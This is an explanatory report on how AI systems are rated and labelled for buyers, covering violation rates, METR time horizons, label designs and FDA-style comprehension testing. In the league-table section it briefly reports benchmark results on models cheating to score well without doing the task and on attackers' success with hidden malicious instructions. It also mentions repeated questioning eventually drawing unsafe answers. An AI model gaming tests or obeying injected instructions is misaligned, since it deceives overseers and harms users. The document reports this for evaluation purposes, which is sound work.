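The share of conversations that are hazardous can matter more than the assistant's grade. An accountant who has as many conversations as the agency, with only 1 in 2,000 of them hazardous, could expect about one violating answer a year from Assistant B. The agency would get more than twice as many from the assistant with the better grade.

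These are averages, and Assistant A would give no violating answers in about 82% of months and Assistant B in about 40%. The calculation also assumes that her clients' hazardous questions are as likely to get a bad answer as the test prompts are. A worried daughter asking about tablets is probably less provocative than a contractor paid to write hazardous prompts, so the estimates may be too high. But the daughter may also talk to the assistant for 20 minutes, which a test of single questions doesn't cover.

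A single rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two assistants both give violating answers 1% of the time. One always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while the other has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. A tester who tries each prompt once can't tell them apart. If the tester tries each prompt ten times, the consistent assistant still fails on 1% of prompts, but the erratic one fails at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of them.

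Real models show both patterns. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task in its capability tests six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Consistent failures are easier to supervise than scattered ones. If an assistant always gives bad advice about one tablet, the vendor can find that question and block it. If the failures are scattered, the vendor has no single question to block, and a client who keeps asking may eventually get an unsafe answer, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

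### Combining the hazards

AILuminate's overall grade pools the answers to all 12,000 prompts. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts, so all hazards have equal weight, though few people would deliberately count a missing disclaimer on a tax question as much as help with a nerve agent.

Other ways of combining the same results can reverse the ranking. Suppose Assistant A gives violating answers to 3.7% of prompts about medicines and 0.1% of prompts in each of 11 other categories, while Assistant B gives them to 0.7% and 1.9% respectively. Their averages are still 0.4% and 1.8%, but B ranks higher if the grade is based on each assistant's worst category, which is 3.7% for A and 1.9% for B.

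| Method | Assistant A | Assistant B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.4% | 1.8% | A |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on medicines | 1.9% | 1.3% | B |
| Worst category | 3.7% | 1.9% | B |
| Separate profile | Medicines 3.7%, others 0.1% | Medicines 0.7%, others 1.9% | Depends on the use |

B scores better than A in the weighted sum once medicines have more than 37.5% of the weight, and the agency might well give them more than that. If all 600 of its hazardous conversations in a year concerned medicines, it could expect about 22 violating answers from A and 4 from B, although the overall rates suggested that A would give fewer.

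Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted sum, and a deployer who considers only its own exposure will give almost no weight to harms that fall on strangers. Grading by the worst category prevents a seller from hiding a serious weakness behind 11 good results, but it ignores those other results, and the worst of 12 uncertain scores is quite likely to look bad partly by chance. A profile keeps all the information, but the buyer has to read 12 results.

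MLCommons publishes an overall grade, intended for non-experts, and a grade for each hazard, intended for experts. But the detailed grades seem more useful to non-expert deployers. A home-care manager knows that her clients ask about medication rather than nerve agents, so the grades for hazards relevant to her work would help her more than the overall grade. Weapons are different because the victims would mostly be people she never deals with. A minimum standard for every product would protect them better than letting her decide how much the weapons grade should count.

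### What a grade leaves out

Reducing a range of scores to one word loses some of what the test measured. With a reference rate of 1.0%, products with violation rates of 0.55% and 1.45% are both Good, although the second gives more than two and a half times as many violating answers. Yet a product with 58 violations in 12,000 prompts is Very Good and one with 62 is Good, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

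A risk matrix, often used in workplace safety reviews, is a grid of likelihood against severity, with cells coloured from green to red. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that these grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

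AILuminate's scale has only one dimension, so a product with more violations never gets a better grade on the same test with the same reference. Cox's reversals reappear when a deployer combines the grade with a rough level of exposure in a grid, which is an obvious way to use it. Suppose the agency calls exposure "high" from 100 hazardous conversations a month. One branch has 95 and uses a product with a 1.4% violation rate, while another has 105 and uses a product with a 0.6% rate. Both products are graded Good, so the grid puts the second branch at higher risk, even though it can expect about 0.6 violating answers a month and the first can expect about 1.3.

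The simplest remedy is to print the figure and its range beside the grade, for example "Very Good: 0.4% (0.3–0.5%)". If the range crosses a threshold, the issuer can name both grades, as in "Good to Very Good". A stricter issuer could award the better grade only if the whole range clears the threshold. Assistant A would then be rated Good, because its range extends to 0.51%. This rule protects buyers better and rewards developers for larger tests, but it marks down a good product that has had only a small test. Whichever rule the issuer adopts, a deployer needs the percentage to estimate how many incidents to expect in, say, 600 conversations.

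### A capability rating in hours

METR's time horizon rates capability in a unit that everybody knows. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR has skilled professionals do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. One simple way to write such a curve is:

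P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

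The 27 hours are how long a skilled person would need for the task, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. The agent also fails half the time on tasks of that length. Readers may naturally but wrongly conclude that they can leave such a model alone for 27 hours. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, makes this kind of mistake when it presents METR's chart as showing how long AI can keep working before it makes errors, a reading METR explicitly rejects.

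Few deployers would accept those odds for paying wages or updating care plans. With a curve of steepness *b* = 1 (an invented value), a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of under seven hours, and 98% on tasks of about 33 minutes. METR (2026) observes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, and that measuring horizons at 99% would take a much larger and better set of tasks. The 33-minute figure therefore illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, and is not an estimate for a real model.

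The headline figure is imprecise even at 50%. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curve shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

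Hours are also an uneven unit of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

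The bigger problem for most deployers is that the test doesn't cover their work. METR's tasks are mostly in software and come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them. According to its note on limitations, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes. Models also do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

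Results from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

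In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses in-house figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. The figures do differ from METR's, but they aren't closely comparable, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and the mix changes as the agents improve. METR's human testers also start each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour" task in its tests may take an experienced employee much less time. The chart can accurately show how fast AI is improving at well-defined software work and still be a poor guide to what AI can do in an ordinary office.

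METR puts more weight on the long-run trend than on any one model's horizon, and considers a 10% or 20% difference between leading models too small to matter. A home-care manager who wants an assistant to draft the weekly rota would learn more by having each product plan a few past weeks and comparing the results with her coordinator's rotas.

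## What kinds of label let a buyer compare AI systems?

The home-care manager is unlikely to work out violation rates herself. She needs a comparative label, a standard summary that lets buyers compare systems on the same scale. Food, medicines and fridges have had standard labels for decades, and designers of AI labels borrow from all three. Most of their proposals follow one of five designs. The table uses invented entries to show what the manager might see under each.

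| Design | What it gives the buyer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | A mark for passing a minimum standard | Approved | Approved |
| Graded scale | A letter or word for how well the product did | B | D |
| Panel of facts | Several results under fixed headings | Violating answers: 0.4%. Languages: 12 | Violating answers: 1.8%. Languages: 30 |
| Information card | A description in words | "May give wrong advice about medicines. Ask a pharmacist." | "Can make mistakes. Check important answers." |
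| League table | A rank among competitors | 3rd of 9 | 6th of 9 |

The seal would not help her choose between these two products, and the card might put her off A, the better one, because its vendor was more candid.

### Seals

A seal shows that a product has passed a minimum standard, with no further grades. Switzerland has one for digital services, the Digital Trust Label. Auditors from SGS, a testing company, check a service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, according to the company's *Digital Trust Label Certification*. A panel of experts then reviews the findings. A service that meets every criterion gets the label for three years.

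The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation that created the Digital Trust Label, added criteria for AI in June 2024. Its *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) lists 43 criteria, so SGS's figure of 35 seems to be out of date. For example, providers must tell users where the AI may be unreliable and let them ask for a person to review an algorithm's output. SGS has run the whole scheme since January 2025, when it announced the handover in *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025).

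The seal has advantages for a buyer without specialists. It covers the finished service, whereas most AI test results describe the model alone. An outside auditor has checked the service, and the buyer has nothing to interpret. But most of the AI criteria require a notice or a procedure and set no level of performance. For example, a provider must have some way of assessing its algorithm's accuracy, but the criteria set no minimum, so Assistants A and B could both pass.

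The Swiss Digital Initiative calls its label a combination of an organic seal and a nutrition table. A nutrition table helps buyers compare cereals because the numbers differ, but every service with this label has a pass on every line. A missing label is also hard to interpret, because the vendor may have failed the audit or never applied. The three years between audits is a long time for an AI product, since the vendor could replace the underlying model several times in that period.

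### Graded scales

The AI Ethics Impact Group (2020), led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, proposed an ethics label inspired by the EU's energy label. VDE (2022) planned to grade AI systems from A to G in separate categories such as transparency, fairness and robustness. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* describes the method in detail and covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.

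VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. An assessor divides each value into criteria, chooses indicators for each criterion, and looks for observable evidence to assess each indicator. For the value of transparency, a criterion might be the documentation of training data, an indicator might be whether the developer recorded where the data came from, and the observable would be that record. The assessor then combines the indicator results into a result for each criterion, and the criterion results into a grade for each value. The assessor could be the developer or an outside auditor.

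A buyer could compare two systems value by value if equally strict assessors had graded both. That condition is hard to meet because a grade for fairness depends heavily on what the assessor thinks fairness requires, whereas a fridge's energy class comes from a measurement of electricity use that another laboratory can repeat. Judd and McGregor argue in *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels* that labels built on broad dimensions such as fairness have not conveyed safety to consumers, who interpret the words differently or not at all. They add that even expert raters frequently disagree about whether a particular chatbot exchange is safe.

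Progress towards a label has been slow. Casadomo (2024), a Spanish trade publication, reported in November that VDE, the engineers' association IEEE and a group called Positive AI had published a joint specification with grades on six principles, which it described as the basis for a future label. AILuminate's grades are narrower than VDE's, but they come from counting violating answers, and MLCommons has already published them for real products.

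### Panels of facts

The most ambitious AI panel so far is the "AI Nutrition Label" from ImpactBench, a project that researchers at MIT and several other universities launched in October 2026. The label covers how a chatbot affects the person using it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) defines 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as encouraging a user to think a problem through, and 349 describe harmful ones, such as excessive flattery.

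For each metric, the researchers generated three scenarios and made a teenage and an adult version of each. A language model played the user for up to six turns to provoke a failure by the chatbot. In one scenario, a learner who couldn't decide between a design course and a programming course kept demanding a direct answer and then brought up the enrolment deadline. Another model classified whether the behaviour occurred in each conversation. The ten chatbots each went through 4,854 conversations, for a total of 48,540.

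The label turns the results into letter grades. These are some of the lines for two of the models:

| Line on the label | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | B- (0.71) | C+ (0.69) |
| Avoids factual hallucination | A- | A- |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Avoids financial and legal harm | B- | C |
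| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

This is much closer to what a deployer needs than a system card. The home-care manager could go straight to the line on unsafe advice, where Luna does better. A school choosing a homework tutor would see from the last line that neither model is very good at getting pupils to think for themselves. All ten models took the same test, and no seller filled in its own results. The lines about harm are especially useful for choosing because the models differ more there. Pass rates ranged from 29.8% to 68.4% for avoiding harmful behaviour, but only from 59.2% to 75.1% for helpful behaviour.

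The grades are less certain than they look. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the judging model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. But the experts reviewed only a small part of the test, and the researchers say this doesn't validate all 809 metrics. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. The judging model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second. Language models may favour answers that resemble their own, so Luna's second place would be easier to trust with a different judge.

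The conversations are deliberately difficult, so an F for learning does not mean that the model fails most pupils in ordinary use. The researchers tested models through the interface for software developers, without the instructions and safeguards that a finished product adds. They measured what the chatbot did, and have no evidence yet on whether its users became more dependent or learned less.

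A much thinner panel comes from Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, proposes that developers of base models publish a short fact sheet with every release, containing six items:

- the date at which the model's knowledge ends
- its release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
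- links to the terms of service
- results on objective, standardised benchmarks, where these are well established.

The law would require the sheet, but start-ups that adapt somebody else's model would be exempt. Perault argues that heavier disclosure rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. He also argues that many such rules would be unconstitutional in the United States, where courts generally allow the government to compel commercial disclosures only if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against Californian disclosure laws for online companies, and concludes that courts would also rule against requirements that make developers speculate about future risks or bias.

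His firm would benefit from lighter rules for start-ups, but his point about the burden is fair, since writing a long report takes a much larger share of a ten-person company's time than of Google's. The panel would also be easy to compare, and its link to the terms of service would have saved the home-care manager some searching in the system card. However, a buyer could read the first five items without learning anything about hazards. The sixth could fill that gap, because the share of hazardous prompts that drew a violating answer can be measured without speculation. But developers would probably dispute which answers count as violating, and Perault's test would exclude a controversial measure.

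The exemption for start-ups is also a problem because the home-care agency would most likely buy its assistant from a company that had adapted a base model, and the fact sheet would describe only the base model. Perault would accept a requirement for such companies to report facts they know, including benchmark results for their own product. A sheet with those facts would be more useful to the manager.

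### Information cards

Singapore published voluntary guidelines for a chatbot information card in July 2026. IMDA, the government agency responsible, compares the card to the label on a medicine. The card covers four topics in plain language: what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA wants at least one concrete statement on each topic, such as a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify important answers. It does not count general assurances such as "We take safety seriously."

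The organisation that makes the chatbot available writes the card, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or an airline for its customer service bot. If the home-care manager's agency were in Singapore, she would write the card and her clients would read it. She would have to explain the assistant's limitations, but IMDA expects her to disclose only what is reasonably available to her and does not ask her to vouch for the model developer's internal tests. Her card could be no better than the information her supplier gave her. The guidelines don't cover chatbots that only staff use, so a social work department with an AI note-taker would have no reason to write one.

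Standard headings help buyers find the same information for two products, but they don't make the answers comparable, because a card may describe how well the safeguards work without giving a test score. If one card lists "strict filters for younger users" and another "age-appropriate protections", a parent can't tell which chatbot is safer. IMDA considers universal safety thresholds impractical because risks vary so much between uses. It hopes the public will hold companies to the commitments on their cards.

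A carer can act on a written instruction on a card, such as "Do not use this assistant to decide on a dose", more easily than on a B for unsafe advice. A card therefore works best alongside a comparative label. The manager can use the label to choose a product, and her staff and clients can refer to the card when they use it. IMDA also asks for the date and version on each card, and for an update when a change of model or safeguards significantly affects users.

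### League tables

A league table gives the buyer a ready-made comparison. The best-known one for AI safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. In the July 2026 edition, still the newest in early December, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

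The institute's researchers collect public documents and survey the companies. The experts decide how to weigh this evidence, and the published grade is the average of their scores. Several of the experts are prominent advocates of stronger safety measures, so they may grade strictly, but they can still rank companies fairly. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, a reader can't tell whether all seven experts gave a company a C+ or some gave it As and others Fs.

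The more important limitation for a buyer is that the index grades companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. They cover things like whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future AI. If Assistants A and B both ran on OpenAI models, the manager would see the same C for both. The grade might reasonably influence a large organisation choosing a supplier for several years, since a company's policies affect products it has not yet built.

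The companies rank differently on current harms, the domain closest to an ordinary deployer's concerns, than they do overall. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta is fourth overall with a D+, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each got a D-. For current harms, Meta got a D-, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-.

A league table can also rank products. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 resisted hidden malicious instructions best. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against those models, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Another benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. Google's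 Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. A single grade for Google would hide that its models led one test while another of its models was among the weakest on the other. The cheating test used only 25 scenarios, so small gaps between models on it deserve little weight.

A rank also doesn't show how far apart the systems are. The manager needs the rates to tell whether the third-placed assistant is almost as safe as the first or ten times worse.

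### How the EU energy label ran out of letters

Many AI labels are modelled on the energy label, which is also a warning to their designers. The EU introduced it for fridges in the mid-1990s, with classes from A (most efficient) to G (least efficient). As appliances improved, the top class filled up. Tightening the thresholds would have meant downgrading products already on sale, so the EU added classes above A. Fridges could earn A+ and A++ from 2004, and a 2010 directive allowed A+++.

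The EU's minimum efficiency rules removed the least efficient appliances from the market, and by the mid-2010s A+ was the lowest class that most new fridges could legally have. A shopper who saw "A+" might well have thought the fridge was outstanding, when it was among the least efficient in the shop.

*Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen, 2012) tested the effect of the extra classes. In a choice experiment, German consumers repeatedly chose between imaginary televisions that differed in price, energy class and other features, which let the researchers calculate how much weight people gave each feature. People gave energy efficiency less weight when the scale included the plus grades than when it ran from A to G. A likely reason is that A+++ and A look like two versions of the same good mark, while A and D look like success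 and failure, although both pairs are three classes apart.

The choices were hypothetical and concerned one product in one country. The direction of the effect should still carry over to AI, because it depends on how people read letter grades. Its size may not, since most people know roughly what electricity costs them but have no similar sense of how much harm unsafe advice does.

In 2017 the EU decided to return to a plain A-to-G scale for energy labels, and the new labels reached shops in March 2021, starting with fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. An A+++ fridge could become a C without any change to the fridge. To keep the top class from filling up again, Regulation 2017/1369 also requires the EU to set the thresholds for a rescaled label so that it expects no product to be in class A at first and most products to take at least ten years to get there. The European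 Commission must consider a new scale once 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B together.

### Rating products that improve within months

A rating scale for AI capability can't realistically leave ten years of headroom. METR estimates that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if each class on a seven-letter scale covered one doubling and today's best models started in G, the lowest class, their successors would reach A in under 22 months. To leave ten years of headroom, the threshold for class A would have to be about ten billion times today's time horizon of 27 hours, or well over 100 million years of full-time work.

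Frequent rescaling would keep the letters useful, but it would confuse buyers who remembered last year's grade. An issuer could reduce the confusion by including the year in the grade, as in "B on the 2026 scale". For capability, it may be better to replace the letters with the measured result and its date. Computer memory is labelled by measured size rather than by a grade from A to G, and buyers have coped with the change from megabytes to gigabytes.

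The thresholds for a hazard grade, by contrast, should stay fixed for as long as the acceptable level of harm does. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 250 hazardous questions will harm about as many clients in 2028 as in 2026, however much its competitors improve. If every product eventually earns an A, buyers can no longer use the grade to choose, but they also have much less need to. The issuer could then replace the scale with a seal, or keep the grades and add a tougher test. It would have to update the test prompts in any case, because people keep inventing new ways to get round safeguards.

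### One grade or several

The energy label can use one large letter because the letter represents one quantity, efficiency, rather than the fridge's overall quality. But efficiency alone can mislead, since a huge fridge in a good class may use more electricity than a small one in a worse class. The label therefore also shows annual consumption in kilowatt-hours. An AI label needs a rate beside the grade for the same reason.

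"Safety" and "impact" ratings combine many quantities, so the overall result depends on how the issuer weighs them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated their results on avoiding harm in two ways. Luna came second out of ten when every conversation had equal weight, but fourth when each of the 26 source benchmarks with harm metrics had equal weight. Neither method is wrong, but a buyer who saw only the rank would not know that it depended on the choice of weights.

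Separate lines also have a drawback, because each rests on less evidence. GLM-5.2, an open model that ranked ninth overall for helpful behaviour, beat the overall leader, GPT-5.6 Terra, on helpful financial behaviour by 63.0% to 53.7%. That gap is only five conversations out of 54, which is a weak reason for a debt advice charity to prefer GLM. A label with 14 lines will produce a few surprising winners, some of them by luck.

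An overall grade also lets a council write "at least a B" into a tender, and lets a manager with twenty minutes narrow ten products down to three. For the final choice, she is better off with about six separate ratings, each for a harm she would recognise if it happened to a client. The issuer should merge ratings that have too few tests behind them, or mark them as uncertain.

### One label for every use, or a label for each

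A general label has to suit an accountant, a school and a home-care agency. Judd and McGregor think this can't work for safety, because the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Diet advice, for example, is much riskier for somebody with an eating disorder. They propose separate labels for specific uses and hazards. To rate a system that screens job applicants, they would give it identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups and measure the difference in scores. They would also count how often it failed to recommend the best-qualified candidate. An employer can understand both results without knowing any theory of fairness.

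Judd and McGregor's paper is a proposal with work in progress, and it reports no results. The obvious objection is that the scheme needs too many labels, since twenty uses, ten products and a new version of each product every three months would require 800 a year. They hope to keep up by automating the tests. That would reduce the work of running the tests but not of designing them, because someone who knows home care still has to think of questions like the one about three missed heart tablets.

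Issuers can save money by running one large set of tests and choosing which results to show on each sector's label. A home-care label could show results on medicines, self-harm and invented facts, while a school's label could cover sexual content and support for learning. The issuer would need to write new tests only where the common set had gaps. Every label should also include results on harms to outsiders, such as help with weapons or fraud, since few deployers would ask for them.

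The AI Ethics Impact Group's proposal also sorts uses into five classes, separate from the letter grades, which describe the system whatever its use. Class 0 raises no ethical concerns that need attention, and in class 4 nobody should use an algorithm to make the decision. A regulator or a cautious buyer could combine the two and require, say, at least a C for reliability in class 1 and an A in class 3. A tester would rate the product once, and each deployer would only have to identify its own class.

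### A short label with the evidence behind it

Linking a short label to more detailed information removes much of the conflict between short and detailed labels. Since 2021 the EU energy label has had a QR code that links to the product's entry in a public database. IMDA recommends a summary that readers can expand. ImpactBench has three layers: the nutrition label for one model, a page for comparing models by subject, and a page with the individual metrics and scenarios. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) suggests that a parent might stop at the label, a teacher might compare two models on learning, and a journalist or regulator could trace a grade to the transcripts behind it.

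For the home-care manager, the top layer might read "Unsafe advice about medicines: Good, 0.4% of hazardous questions, tested October 2026". She could click once to see the margin of error, the results for the other assistant, and the exact version and safeguards the tester examined. The last layer would hold sample questions and answers, but not the official prompts.

A buyer may never open the lower layers of a label, so the top layer has to include anything that would change her decision. If the tester examined the bare model and she is buying a product that runs it with different instructions, a warning about that difference belongs beside the grade. The lower layers can still protect her, because rival developers and suspicious journalists have good reason to read them and to complain publicly if the evidence doesn't support the grade.

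## Do people understand AI ratings, and how is that tested?

Finding out whether care managers draw the right conclusion from a line such as "Unsafe advice about medicines: Good, 0.4% of hazardous questions" requires a comprehension test, in which they are shown the line and asked questions that have right and wrong answers. Medicine regulators can require such tests, and standards bodies set pass marks for safety signs. Researchers who study AI labels have more often asked whether people like or trust a label, which is easier to find out but much less useful.

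Studies of labels often mix up four outcomes. For the home-care manager, they would look like this:

| Outcome | What the manager does | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the label and its parts | "What do you remember seeing on the page?" |
| Understanding | Draws the correct conclusion | "According to the label, which assistant gives fewer unsafe answers about medicines?" |
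| Trusting | Believes the label, or the product | "How sure are you that this grade is accurate?" |
| Applying | Uses the label correctly for her own agency | "Is this assistant suitable for your clients? Why?" |

A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence for the others. A manager may trust a seal completely because she thinks it guarantees accurate advice, when the auditors only checked the vendor's procedures. In that case, a label that raises trust adds to her misplaced confidence in the advice.

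### How the FDA tests medicine labels

Americans who buy a medicine without a prescription have no doctor to explain the label, much as the home-care manager has no AI specialist. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore require a manufacturer to test whether people understand the label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises the company to start with the messages that would be most harmful to misunderstand, such as the dose or a warning about other medicines. Before the study begins, the company sets a target for how well people should understand each of these messages.

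Interviewers then give people the label and ask about invented cases. In one of the FDA's examples, Sally is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and the interviewer asks whether that is okay or not okay. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the interviewer also asks for a reason. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer will pick it as the responsible thing to say. A test of AI labels would have the same problem with "ask a colleague to check".

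The FDA wants these studies to include people who read poorly. It asks companies to identify them with a reading test, because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads. It also recommends writing labels for a reading age of about 9 to 11, and never above the level of American eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14.

A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its score is above the target, so a small study with a score of 91% would not meet a 90% target.

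The FDA has put a label of its own through this procedure. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and its manufacturers had said that the required consumer studies were a barrier to selling it without a prescription. The FDA therefore wrote a model label and hired contractors to test it on 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. As FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes, each person first talked through what they would do for a friend who had overdosed, then answered questions about invented cases. Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020), in *FDA Initiative for Drug Facts Label for Over-the-Counter Naloxone*, published the results, including these:

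| Message | Target | Correct answers (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0–97.1%) | Pass |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9–99.0%) | Pass |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9–92.4%) | Fail |
| All three steps together | 85% | 81.1% (78.0–83.9%) | Fail |

At least 90% of people understood each of the three steps, but only 81% understood all of them. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) lists this among the main weaknesses of American medicine labels, which are bad at conveying anything that requires readers to combine several pieces of information. AI labels are likely to have the same problem, because a deployer has to combine a grade with her own exposure and the version of the product she is buying.

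The FDA accepted the label even though it met only six of its eight targets. The agency argued that the instruction to call 911 had nearly met its target, that the scoring had been strict, and that the people most likely to use naloxone probably understood it better than the score suggested. The FDA was judging its own label, although the reviewers had not helped run the study. The decision is still easy to defend, because without it people would probably have died for lack of naloxone. A company that wants to put a grade on its chatbot can't make that argument, so it should decide before the test what it will do if the grade narrowly misses a target.

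Labels often fall just short of their comprehension targets. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) tested the label of the contraceptive Opill on 703 people. Nine of the 14 most important messages met the 90% target, and the lower limits for the other five were all above 82%. The FDA approved the pill for sale without a prescription.

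### Applying a label to one's own case

A person may understand that someone else shouldn't take a drug and still not realise that the same warning applies to them. The FDA has a separate method for testing this, the self-selection study, in which people read the label and decide whether the medicine is suitable for them. The researchers then compare each decision with the person's medical history.

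FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts the decisions into four groups. Suppose 200 care managers read the label for Assistant A and decide whether it suits their agency, and an expert who has studied each agency checks their decisions (all figures are invented):

| | Suits the agency | Does not suit the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Manager chooses it | 110, correct | 30, wrong |
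| Manager rejects it | 10, wrong | 50, correct |

Overall, 160 of the 200 managers (80%) decided correctly. But of the 80 whose agencies the AI system did not suit, only 50 (62.5%) rejected it. If the label is meant to protect clients, the second figure matters more, and an issuer who reported only the first would hide the fact that 30 managers failed to reject an unsuitable system. This is one reason the FDA asks companies to choose the main measure before the study.

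The FDA also lets companies define acceptable exceptions in advance, such as a 54-year-old who chooses a medicine for people aged 55 and over because her birthday is next month. For an AI label, a reasonable exception might be a manager who chooses an unsuitable assistant but plans to have a nurse approve every answer about medicines.

The two kinds of result can differ widely, as they did for Opill. In testimony to the FDA's advisers, the research and advocacy group NCHR argued that the evidence for the pill had serious gaps. It cited a study in which more than half of the women who had unexplained vaginal bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor wrongly decided that the pill was suitable for them. These women were a small part of the study population, but the warning was meant for them.

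Neither kind of study shows what people do at home, as the FDA says in both documents. It recommends watching people actually use the product to find that out.

### Dangerous misreadings

Some wrong answers are worse than others. A visitor who doesn't understand the sign above a tap may ask somebody, but one who reads "not drinking water" as "drinking water" may fall ill. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* reports that a draft of ANSI Z535.3, the American standard for safety symbols, recommended that at least 85% of people interpret a symbol correctly and that no more than 5% make a "critical confusion", meaning a dangerous misreading.

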